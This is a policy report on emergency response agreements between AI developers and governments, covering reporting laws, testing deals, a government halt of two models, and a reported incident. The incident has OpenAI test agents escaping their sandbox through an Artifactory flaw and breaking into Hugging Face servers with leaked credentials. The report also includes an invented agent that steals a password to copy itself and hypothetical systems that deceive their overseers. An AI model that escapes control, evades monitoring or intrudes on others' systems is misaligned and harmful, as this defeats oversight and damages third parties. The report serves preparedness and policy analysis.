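# Whether advance response agreements between AI developers and governments hold in an emergency

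## What an advance response agreement is and how to tell whether it held

An advance response agreement is a written arrangement, made before an emergency, that sets out what a company and a government will each do if one occurs. Nuclear operators, oil companies, banks, vaccine makers and airlines have long had such arrangements with governments. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make them too, in case a model helps someone build a weapon, attacks other people's computers or escapes its developer's control. The agreements are meant to settle who tells whom, how fast, who may order a halt and who helps, so that people don't have to argue about these things in a crisis.

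An advance response agreement has to connect incident reporting to incident response, because a government office may be able to receive reports but have nobody who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates the two in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal one-way notice triggered by a defined event, while incident response is the work of containing the harm and recovering from it. The brief distinguishes both from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in every direction.

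### The parts of an agreement

Suppose an AI laboratory runs a coding agent, a model that writes and executes software with little supervision. At 11 p.m. on a Friday the agent, stuck on a task, finds an engineer's password in a shared file. Without being told to, it uses the password to rent servers from a cloud company abroad and starts copies of itself there. The copies carry on with the task and begin to probe other customers' machines for more computing power. An agreement needs seven parts to be useful here.

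The trigger is the event or threshold that puts the agreement into operation, and it must be clear enough for a tired engineer to recognise. "A copy of the model is running on computers that the company does not manage" leaves less room for argument than "loss of control". Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing triggers too wide, since many trivial reports can hide the serious ones. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow triggers, but the danger is real. Somebody must also activate the agreement by deciding that the event meets the trigger and that the agreed steps must begin.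 *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, advises planners to write down who has the authority to do this. If only the chief executive has it, the response cannot begin while the chief executive is unreachable.

Notice is the message one party sends to tell the other that an incident has occurred. It must go to an address that someone monitors on weekends, and the company must be able to send it before it has all the facts. On Saturday, the laboratory knows that the copies exist but not why. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a deadline that assumes a finished investigation will produce either unreliable reports or an unrealistic burden. A sensible agreement requires a short first message and lets the company correct it later.

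Escalation means passing that message from whoever opened it to people with the authority to act on it. The official on duty must know whom to wake, including someone who can reach another government, since the servers are abroad.

The agreement also has to establish who may order what. The laboratory can stop the agent on its own machines, but it cannot switch off a foreign company's servers, and that company may refuse to do so without a legal order. The agreement has to establish whose decision prevails if the laboratory and officials disagree. For example, the laboratory may want to leave one copy running to learn what it is doing, while officials want every copy off. Many governments can also use emergency powers to set aside ordinary rules or contracts in a crisis.

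Promised resources are the people, equipment and access that each side has agreed to provide. Here the laboratory must provide engineers who know the model, and the government must provide security specialists. Nobody may notice beforehand that a promise can't be kept, for instance when a company has promised the same ten engineers to three governments.

Verification is how each side checks the other's claims. When the laboratory reports that it has deleted every copy, officials need independent evidence, such as the cloud company's billing records. A new test of the agent proves little, because models may behave differently in tests than in use, as Somani and colleagues point out.

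Finally, the agreement must settle who declares the emergency over, and on what condition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which cuts a system off from the computers, networks and power it depends on, and threat neutralisation, which removes the danger itself. If a laboratory lifts containment before neutralisation, for example by restoring its network connections while a copy of the system remains on a server that nobody checked, the incident begins again.

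### Legal forms, and what each side can do about a breach

Agreements with the same seven parts can have very different legal force. A statutory duty binds every company the law covers, whether or not the company agreed to it. Under California's SB 53 (September 2025), a developer of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident", one of several serious events defined in the act, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. If a large developer fails to report, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The state owes developers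 little in return. The Office must review the reports, but the act sets no deadline for the review and provides no remedy for a developer whose report goes unread.

If one party breaks a contract, the other can sue for damages or ask a court to order performance, and depending on the terms it can withhold payment or end the contract. But courts take months or years, which is too slow for the laboratory's weekend-long emergency. In an emergency, a contract's effect must therefore come mostly from what the parties prepared because of it and from the prospect of a later lawsuit. Contracts can also displace statutes. For example, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

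A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually creates no legal duty. A party that thinks the other has not kept its commitments can complain or stop cooperating. The memorandum the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic explicitly disclaims legal effect. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which is "voluntary, not legally binding". Neither has a clause on incidents, so they show only the form an advance response agreement might take.

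A public pledge has only one party, the company that announces what it will do. If the company breaks the pledge, a government that relied on it can usually only embarrass the company. California is an exception because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes failure to comply with it a violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

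The remaining form is a plan that a company writes and a regulator approves, as under US oil spill law. With narrow exceptions, a tanker or offshore platform that needs a response plan may not handle oil until the government has approved the plan, and must then operate according to it. This gives the government strong leverage before an accident but less during one, since withdrawing permission to operate does nothing about oil already in the water. The company cannot use compliance with the approved plan as a defense against liability, and it cannot hold the government liable for damage arising from the government's part in the plan.

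### Three tests of whether an agreement held

An agreement holds if the parties trigger it when they should, follow it, and act differently than they would have without it. This standard is harder to meet than the usual one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses emergency readiness by asking whether a plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements to coordinate, whether they have rehearsed an emergency, and whether they have handled any real incidents since 2024. These things are useful to know, but a government could meet all four criteria with a plan that nobody consulted when it was needed.

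Whether the parties triggered an agreement is mostly a matter of record. If they did not, the reason needs interpreting, because the remedy depends on it. The people in charge may have ignored a threshold that the event had plainly crossed, or they may have read it correctly, but its drafters had set it so high that a serious event could fall below it.

FEMA tells planners that plans are not scripts, and a team that departs from a step because the step has become useless is doing its job. Judging whether people followed an agreement therefore also means establishing which parts they used, ignored or replaced, and why.

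Whether an agreement made a difference is the test that most often goes unexamined. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) distinguishes a state's compliance with international law from the law's effectiveness, meaning that it changed the state's behaviour. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the laboratory's agreement requires notice within 24 hours. If its security chief would have telephoned the ministry that afternoon anyway, the laboratory complied but the agreement achieved nothing. If notice arrived after 30 hours but would otherwise have taken two weeks, the agreement worked even though the laboratory broke it.

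Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what would probably have happened without the agreement. The UK Government's *Test and Learn*, a guide to evaluating policy, describes the usual method of comparing the people a policy affected with a group or period it did not affect. Emergencies are too rare and too unlike one another for that, so evaluators have to use rougher evidence: how the same company behaved before it signed, how similar companies without an agreement behaved in the same event, what other laws or self-interest would have required, and what the people involved were about to do before someone consulted the agreement. A finding that an agreement made a difference is therefore nearly always a judgement of likelihood. It also leaves open whether the difference was for the better, since an agreement can lead people to spend time filling in forms when they should be shutting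 systems down.

### Four intervals

Speed is easier to measure. AI incidents can be compared by four intervals: from occurrence to detection, from detection to notice, from notice to escalation, and from escalation to action. In the invented case, the copies start at 11 p.m. on Friday. An engineer spots them ten hours later, at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and the laboratory sends notice six hours after that, at 3 p.m. At 10 a.m. on Sunday, another 19 hours later, the notice reaches an official with the power to act, and the cloud company cuts off the servers at noon. The government took just over half of the total 37 hours to get the notice to that official.

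Public health already measures outbreak responses against deadlines set in advance. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities and seven days to complete a set of early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, because existing tools scored a country's capacities but not their performance in real outbreaks. Twenty-two events met the target for detection, 29 for notification and 20 for response, but only 11 met all three. Officials chose which events to review, so these shares do not describe outbreaks in general. The review is more useful for showing where delays arose, which was mostly in clinics and communities for detection and most often at district or state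 level for notification. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered all 1,435 events that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. Half met the full target, and performance was weakest on notification.

The definitions need some care when applied to AI. Bochner and colleagues date detection from the first record of an event in any system. An AI company's logs may record everything an agent does within a second, whether or not anyone reads them, so detection has to mean the moment a person or an automatic monitor first flags the problem. Bochner and colleagues date notification from the first report to an authority responsible for action. For AI incidents, it is better to date it from when the company sends the notice, and to count any time the notice spends in the wrong inbox as escalation. The order of these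 steps can also vary, because an engineer may shut an agent down long before anyone informs a government.

Legal deadlines usually cover only part of this sequence. Both deadlines in SB 53 start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't notice one for a year hasn't missed either deadline.

### Planning assumptions

Every agreement rests on planning assumptions, which are what its drafters took for granted about the emergency, such as its size, speed or location. FEMA defines them as what a planning team treats as fact so that it can carry out the plan, and expects responders to replace them with real information once an incident begins. It also lists inaccurate assumptions, especially about threats and the planners' own resources, among planners' common mistakes.

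A plan's assumptions fail in emergencies partly because planners reason from past events, and the event that overwhelms a plan tends to be larger than those. A single cause can also disable several things that the plan treats as independent. The laboratory's agreement may well assume that its engineers can coordinate the response over the company's chat system, but an agent with a stolen password may be able to read the chat.

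If a plan is meant to reassure people, planners also have a reason to keep an assumption they know to be weak, because dropping it would mean admitting that they have no adequate response. *A plan for (certain) failure* (Brown and Eriksson, 2008) reports persistent doubts that plans guide emergency work in any significant way, and observes that they also serve to reassure organisations, policy makers and the public. Guillén (2001), reviewing Lee Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, describes how organisations in nuclear power, oil transport and toxic waste disposal make unrealistic plans, which Clarke calls "fantasy documents", to persuade others that they could cope.

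### Why the evidence must come partly from other fields

No AI incident so far has been a catastrophe. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No known loss of control or other model failure of the kind the act describes has reached either figure. Governments are still preparing for one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But AI incidents so far can show only how agreements perform under mild strain. To see how they perform under severe strain, one has to look at a nuclear accident, an oil well blowout, a failing bank, two pandemics, and the wars and evacuations for which governments called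 on civilian airlines.

Those cases may mislead us about how fast an AI emergency would move, because they unfolded over hours, weeks or months, and people had time to telephone each other. Gruetzemacher argues that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to make decisions, and for accidental ones proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Part of the authority to act would then have to be given to a machine in advance. The older failures are therefore more instructive than the older successes, because an agreement that collapsed when people had days to act is unlikely to do better in minutes, while one that worked when they had time to telephone may not work at the speed of software.

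They may also mislead because in most of them the source of the harm, such as spilled oil, could not act. Bank depositors do react to what the authorities announce, which makes a bank run somewhat closer to the AI case, but they are not trying to defeat the rescue. An AI system that works against its developers might be. Gruetzemacher describes systems that adapt to each countermeasure, deceive the people trying to remove them, or leave dormant copies to restart once the restrictions lift. These scenarios are hypothetical, but if they are even roughly right, the other fields are least useful as guides to how an agreement should handle verification and the end of the emergency.

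## What AI developers and governments had agreed before July 2026

By the start of July 2026, five AI developers had testing agreements with the US government, California had a reporting law in force, and the European Union had a code of practice with reporting deadlines. Almost all of these deal with the period before a model's release or with the notice a company sends after an incident. They contain very little about the hours during an incident when somebody has to decide whether to switch a model off.

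### Agreements to test models and share information

The main federal arrangements are testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators can examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

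Such testing is useful preparation because officials learn roughly what a model can do and which engineer to call about it. But NIST's announcement describes only testing, research and information-sharing. It mentions no event that obliges a company to contact the government, no deadline and no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also made no provision for publishing test results and left out other leading developers.

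President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also tells agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. This is a kind of response arrangement, but it covers flaws in ordinary software and has no procedure for a model that its developer no longer controls. Officials had until 1 August to design the access framework, so it was still a plan in July.

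The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models that developers agree to give it, but neither Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind nor Australia's with Anthropic deals with incidents.

In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum also agreed among themselves to share information about vulnerabilities such as "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security, which includes preparing its own incident response plans. The Forum reports concrete improvements from the first year but gives no example. Governments are not parties to the agreement, though the Forum is exploring ways to share information with them. If one company discovered an intruder in its systems,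 the agreement might help its competitors look for the same intruder, but it would not bring in anyone with legal authority.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came closer to an advance response agreement because it names an event, a recipient and a deadline. The State of California counts any of four things as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model);
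- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred.

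SB 53 has an ordinary 15-day deadline and a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The 24-hour deadline applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses the danger, so the event must already fit the law's definition of one. If thieves copied a model's weights and announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital the next day, nobody would have been hurt yet, so on the plain wording there would be no critical safety incident and the 24 hours would not begin. Any sensible company would call the police, but SB 53 would not require it to.

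New York and Illinois adopted the same four-part definition but changed the reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. Digital Policy Alert records that the legislature passed it on 29 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 6 July. Counting from reasonable belief is an improvement because a company cannot postpone its report until it finishes investigating. Except under the deception clause, the developer must still believe that somebody has been hurt.

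New York also did more than California to ensure that both developers and the state have someone to contact. Large developers must give the state three named contacts and pay the running costs of the office that receives their reports. Illinois requires developers to notify both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, which reduces the risk if one of them misses a notice. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though the audits begin only in 2028.

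All three states leave the response itself mostly to the company, requiring a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework is binding, so a promise in it to suspend a dangerous model within an hour becomes a legal duty, but a company can write something vaguer and take on a vaguer duty. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

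The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets shorter reporting deadlines for more severe incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares the Code with Chinese and American rules, lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay the report.

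| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Action required after notice | Penalty or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | No incident trigger announced | None announced | CAISI | None announced | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409 | A model's cyber capability passes a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to other partners | Federal agencies | None for incidents | None; participation is voluntary |
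| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Office reviews the report | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Office reviews the report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
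| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Both review the report | Yearly outside audit of large developers' safety frameworks from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, graded by type | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, other periods for other harms | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Developer also reports possible corrective measures | The AI Act's duties bind signatories and non-signatories alike |
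| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind | No incident clause | None | None | None | None; not legally binding |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None; sharing is continuous | None announced | Other member companies | Use for safety and security only | None announced |

### Who may order a halt

The column on action after notice is the emptiest in the table. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the act gives neither the power to order a model switched off. The reporting provisions in New York and Illinois don't give officials that power either. The EU is a partial exception, since the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission's enforcement powers over such models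 were not due to begin until August 2026, and the Act provides for the regulator to decide after an evaluation, which is slow for an emergency.

In June 2026 the US government halted two models without using any of these arrangements. The president had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, and its section on frontier models disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. On Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. The same source said that Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government and had its approval to deploy Fable.

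Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no reason but cited laws that control exports of civilian technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

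Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, Americans included, to ensure it complied with the order. It believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5, and considered the jailbreak too narrow a problem to justify a recall. Its engineers met with officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

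The government did not strictly contradict itself, because the executive order had created no new licensing power and Commerce used an old one. But the episode is awkward for emergency planners. Officials could evidently stop a model within hours, yet no existing document set out what evidence would justify this, who would show it to the company, or what the company had to fix before the order lapsed. The letter's restrictions applied "until further notice". Export control is also poorly suited to emergencies because it limits who may use a model, which does little about one that is misbehaving on its developer's own computers.

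### Triggers that wait for harm

A rule about who may order a halt only helps if the responsible official hears of the incident in time. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the triggers for escalating an incident. They built a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as a lower-level "alert" and three as "discard". The sample is small and they chose the cases themselves, so these figures don't measure how often triggers fail, but the exercise did expose design faults in existing rules.

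One fault is to require confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for this, but its threshold for reporting is, if anything, higher than they suggest. They quote wording under which property damage is also enough, but that wording comes from the act's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition that governs reporting omits property damage from the clause on stolen weights and requires death or bodily injury.

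Another fault is assessing incidents only one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one of them might look like a moderate harm, and their combined harm would not be counted under a rule that treats each incident separately. EU financial regulation addresses this by requiring banks to assess together computer failures that share a root cause.

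Thresholds can also be impossible to apply. The EU's AI Act counts certain infringements of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, but a developer could recognise one only after working out every relevant obligation and how a breach would show up in its own data. SB 53 sets clear casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk, but a serious event can fall well below them. The EU's financial rules fall between the two, with several moderate thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

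The last fault is that a rule triggered by an event never applies to harms with no beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. This matters less in an emergency. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm. An emergency agreement could use the same idea, for instance by requiring a call when an agent's attempts to get round its controls suddenly double.

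A hypothetical theft illustrates how the requirement of confirmed harm works in practice. On day 1, a laboratory's security team notices that a very large file left its network overnight and that someone deleted part of the access log. By day 4, the team thinks the file probably contained a model's weights. On day 40, criminals use the copied model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On day 55, investigators connect the attack to the stolen model.

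Under SB 53's definition, the laboratory has nothing to report on day 1 or day 4. It discovers a critical safety incident on day 55, so its report is due on day 70, a month after the death. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would be due on day 58, still 18 days after the death. Shortening the deadline achieves little because most of the delay comes before the laboratory discovers the incident. If the investigators never make the connection, the laboratory never has to report.

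If the trigger were instead a reasonable belief that an outsider has copied the weights, the 72 hours would start on day 4 and notice would be due by day 7, 33 days before the attack. Officials would have a chance to get the receiving server seized, ask cloud companies to look for the model, and warn likely targets, though they might fail because a thief can make a second copy in minutes. The EU Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches appears to work roughly this way, although Gomez and colleagues read the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident as almost always requiring harm.

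Reporting suspected thefts can produce false alarms. For example, an engineer might admit on day 9 to having made an unauthorised backup, and the laboratory would have to withdraw its report. To limit such reports, the Frontier Model Forum would leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. The argument for this is persuasive when applied to jailbreaks, which people find all the time, but much weaker for the suspected theft of an entire model. Such reports ought to be rare, and officials would surely want them even if half proved mistaken.

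Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm occurs only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A theft of weights meets the third condition because the laboratory sees the file leave but only the hospital sees the attack. Whether severe harm is likely depends on the model and the thief. A competitor trying to save on training costs is less alarming than a criminal group, but the laboratory can't tell on day 4 which it is dealing with, which is a good reason to report anyway.

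Some companies will hesitate to report early because the government may order a product off the market the same afternoon, as happened in June. An early trigger would probably work better if the agreement also specified what officials will do with an unconfirmed report.

### Designs for a fuller agreement

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* sets out a more complete design, based on the four phases of an emergency defined in Chinese law. A Chinese standards committee already applied these phases to generative AI in its September 2025 guidelines, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues covers many of the same topics, but only for emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system.

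The cycle begins with prevention and preparedness. Developers would specify in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what protections they will add when a model acquires one. They would also set up dedicated channels to the authorities. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree first on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one. Otherwise, two competent teams could look at the same logs and disagree about whether there was an emergency.

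In the monitoring phase, developers would keep testing their models and watch for suspicious requests, while cloud companies would watch for signs of a model copying itself. Somani and colleagues write that detection now depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, may have nobody watching them. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources and protect employees who raise the alarm.

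In an emergency, the developer would suspend or restrict access to the model, for its own staff as well as the public, and report to the authorities. Cloud companies could withdraw the hardware, and experts the authorities had already vetted could help. The Chinese proposal cites a mild precedent from February 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people. An uncooperative system would be harder to handle. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. If so, detecting the problem an hour sooner could help more than giving notice a day sooner, but none of the deadlines in the table concerns detection. Somani and colleagues also recommend that developers prepare containment measures and rehearse their escalation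 procedures beforehand.

During the recovery that follows, investigators establish what went wrong without assigning blame, and developers revise their policies and rehearse the incident. The results inform the next round of prevention, which makes the process a loop.

The proposal deliberately covers prevention in much more detail than response, comparing its focus to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes. Its response measures specify what companies should do, but not who has the final say when a company and an official disagree about doing it. That may be a smaller problem in China than elsewhere, because regulators there can pressure companies more easily.

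Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that existing safety policies assume prevention will succeed, so the parties would have the important conversations for the first time during a crisis. It proposes precommitment, in which each party binds itself to a response or at least declares one beforehand. A public authority would publish a set of emergency scenarios, and laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario and with what resources. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. Some parties might also post a bond, which they would lose if their declared trigger occurred and they did nothing.

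In the stolen-weights case, the laboratory's plan might assume that a cloud company will isolate the thief's server within an hour, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but someone who reads both will spot the conflict in an afternoon and can fix it months before a theft.

Mengesha supports the argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When the players did not know exactly where the disaster threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. The comparison is limited because the players were uncertain about the threshold, and a registry would show how each party intends to respond, not how dangerous a model is. Still, a laboratory that is unsure how bad things are would benefit from knowing that the cloud company will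 act quickly.

Companies have reasons to resist such plans. A fixed trigger takes discretion away from managers, and a company can bargain better with regulators and competitors if it stays vague about what it would do. A trigger set too low also causes costly false alarms, which, as Mengesha acknowledges, then create pressure to relax it.

### Why most of the terms were voluntary

Officials gave economic reasons for voluntary terms. The preamble to Executive Order 14409 credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and promises to work "collaboratively" with companies. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June version was narrower than the earlier draft. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump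 Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer government review would slow product releases.

Another argument for voluntary terms is more about safety. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits over what they disclose. The testing agreements give this some support, since developers probably wouldn't so readily hand over models without safeguards to an agency that might fine them for what it found. NIST also values the flexibility of its agreements, which the parties can adapt as models change, whereas changing a law would require a legislature to pass an amendment.

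A common objection to voluntary agreements is that companies can decline them or abandon them later. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in the executive order's coverage if major developers decline to take part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development of its models if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. If a company that wants to pause feels unable to do so while its competitors continue, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them.

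The June shutdown further weakens the companies' case. Voluntary terms did not spare Anthropic a compulsory order, and they meant there was no agreed procedure when the order came. Anthropic itself responded by asking for a law. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

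## The Hugging Face attack and California's reporting threshold

These arrangements faced their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. California's emergency office later said the state's new reporting law did not apply.

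### From the first warnings to the public statement

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. The agent could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

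Two months earlier, on 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board.

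At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Early on 11 July agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

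Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and removed the attacker. It announced the attack on Thursday 16 July, saying it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity around Artifactory. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the discovery to 18 or 19 July. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

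Hugging Face therefore took at most a few days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took eight. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it traced the attack to its own agents. It was slower to act on the alert of 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that OpenAI's research systems run on.

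### When the authorities heard

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that the company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, so its report to the FBI could not identify the culprit.

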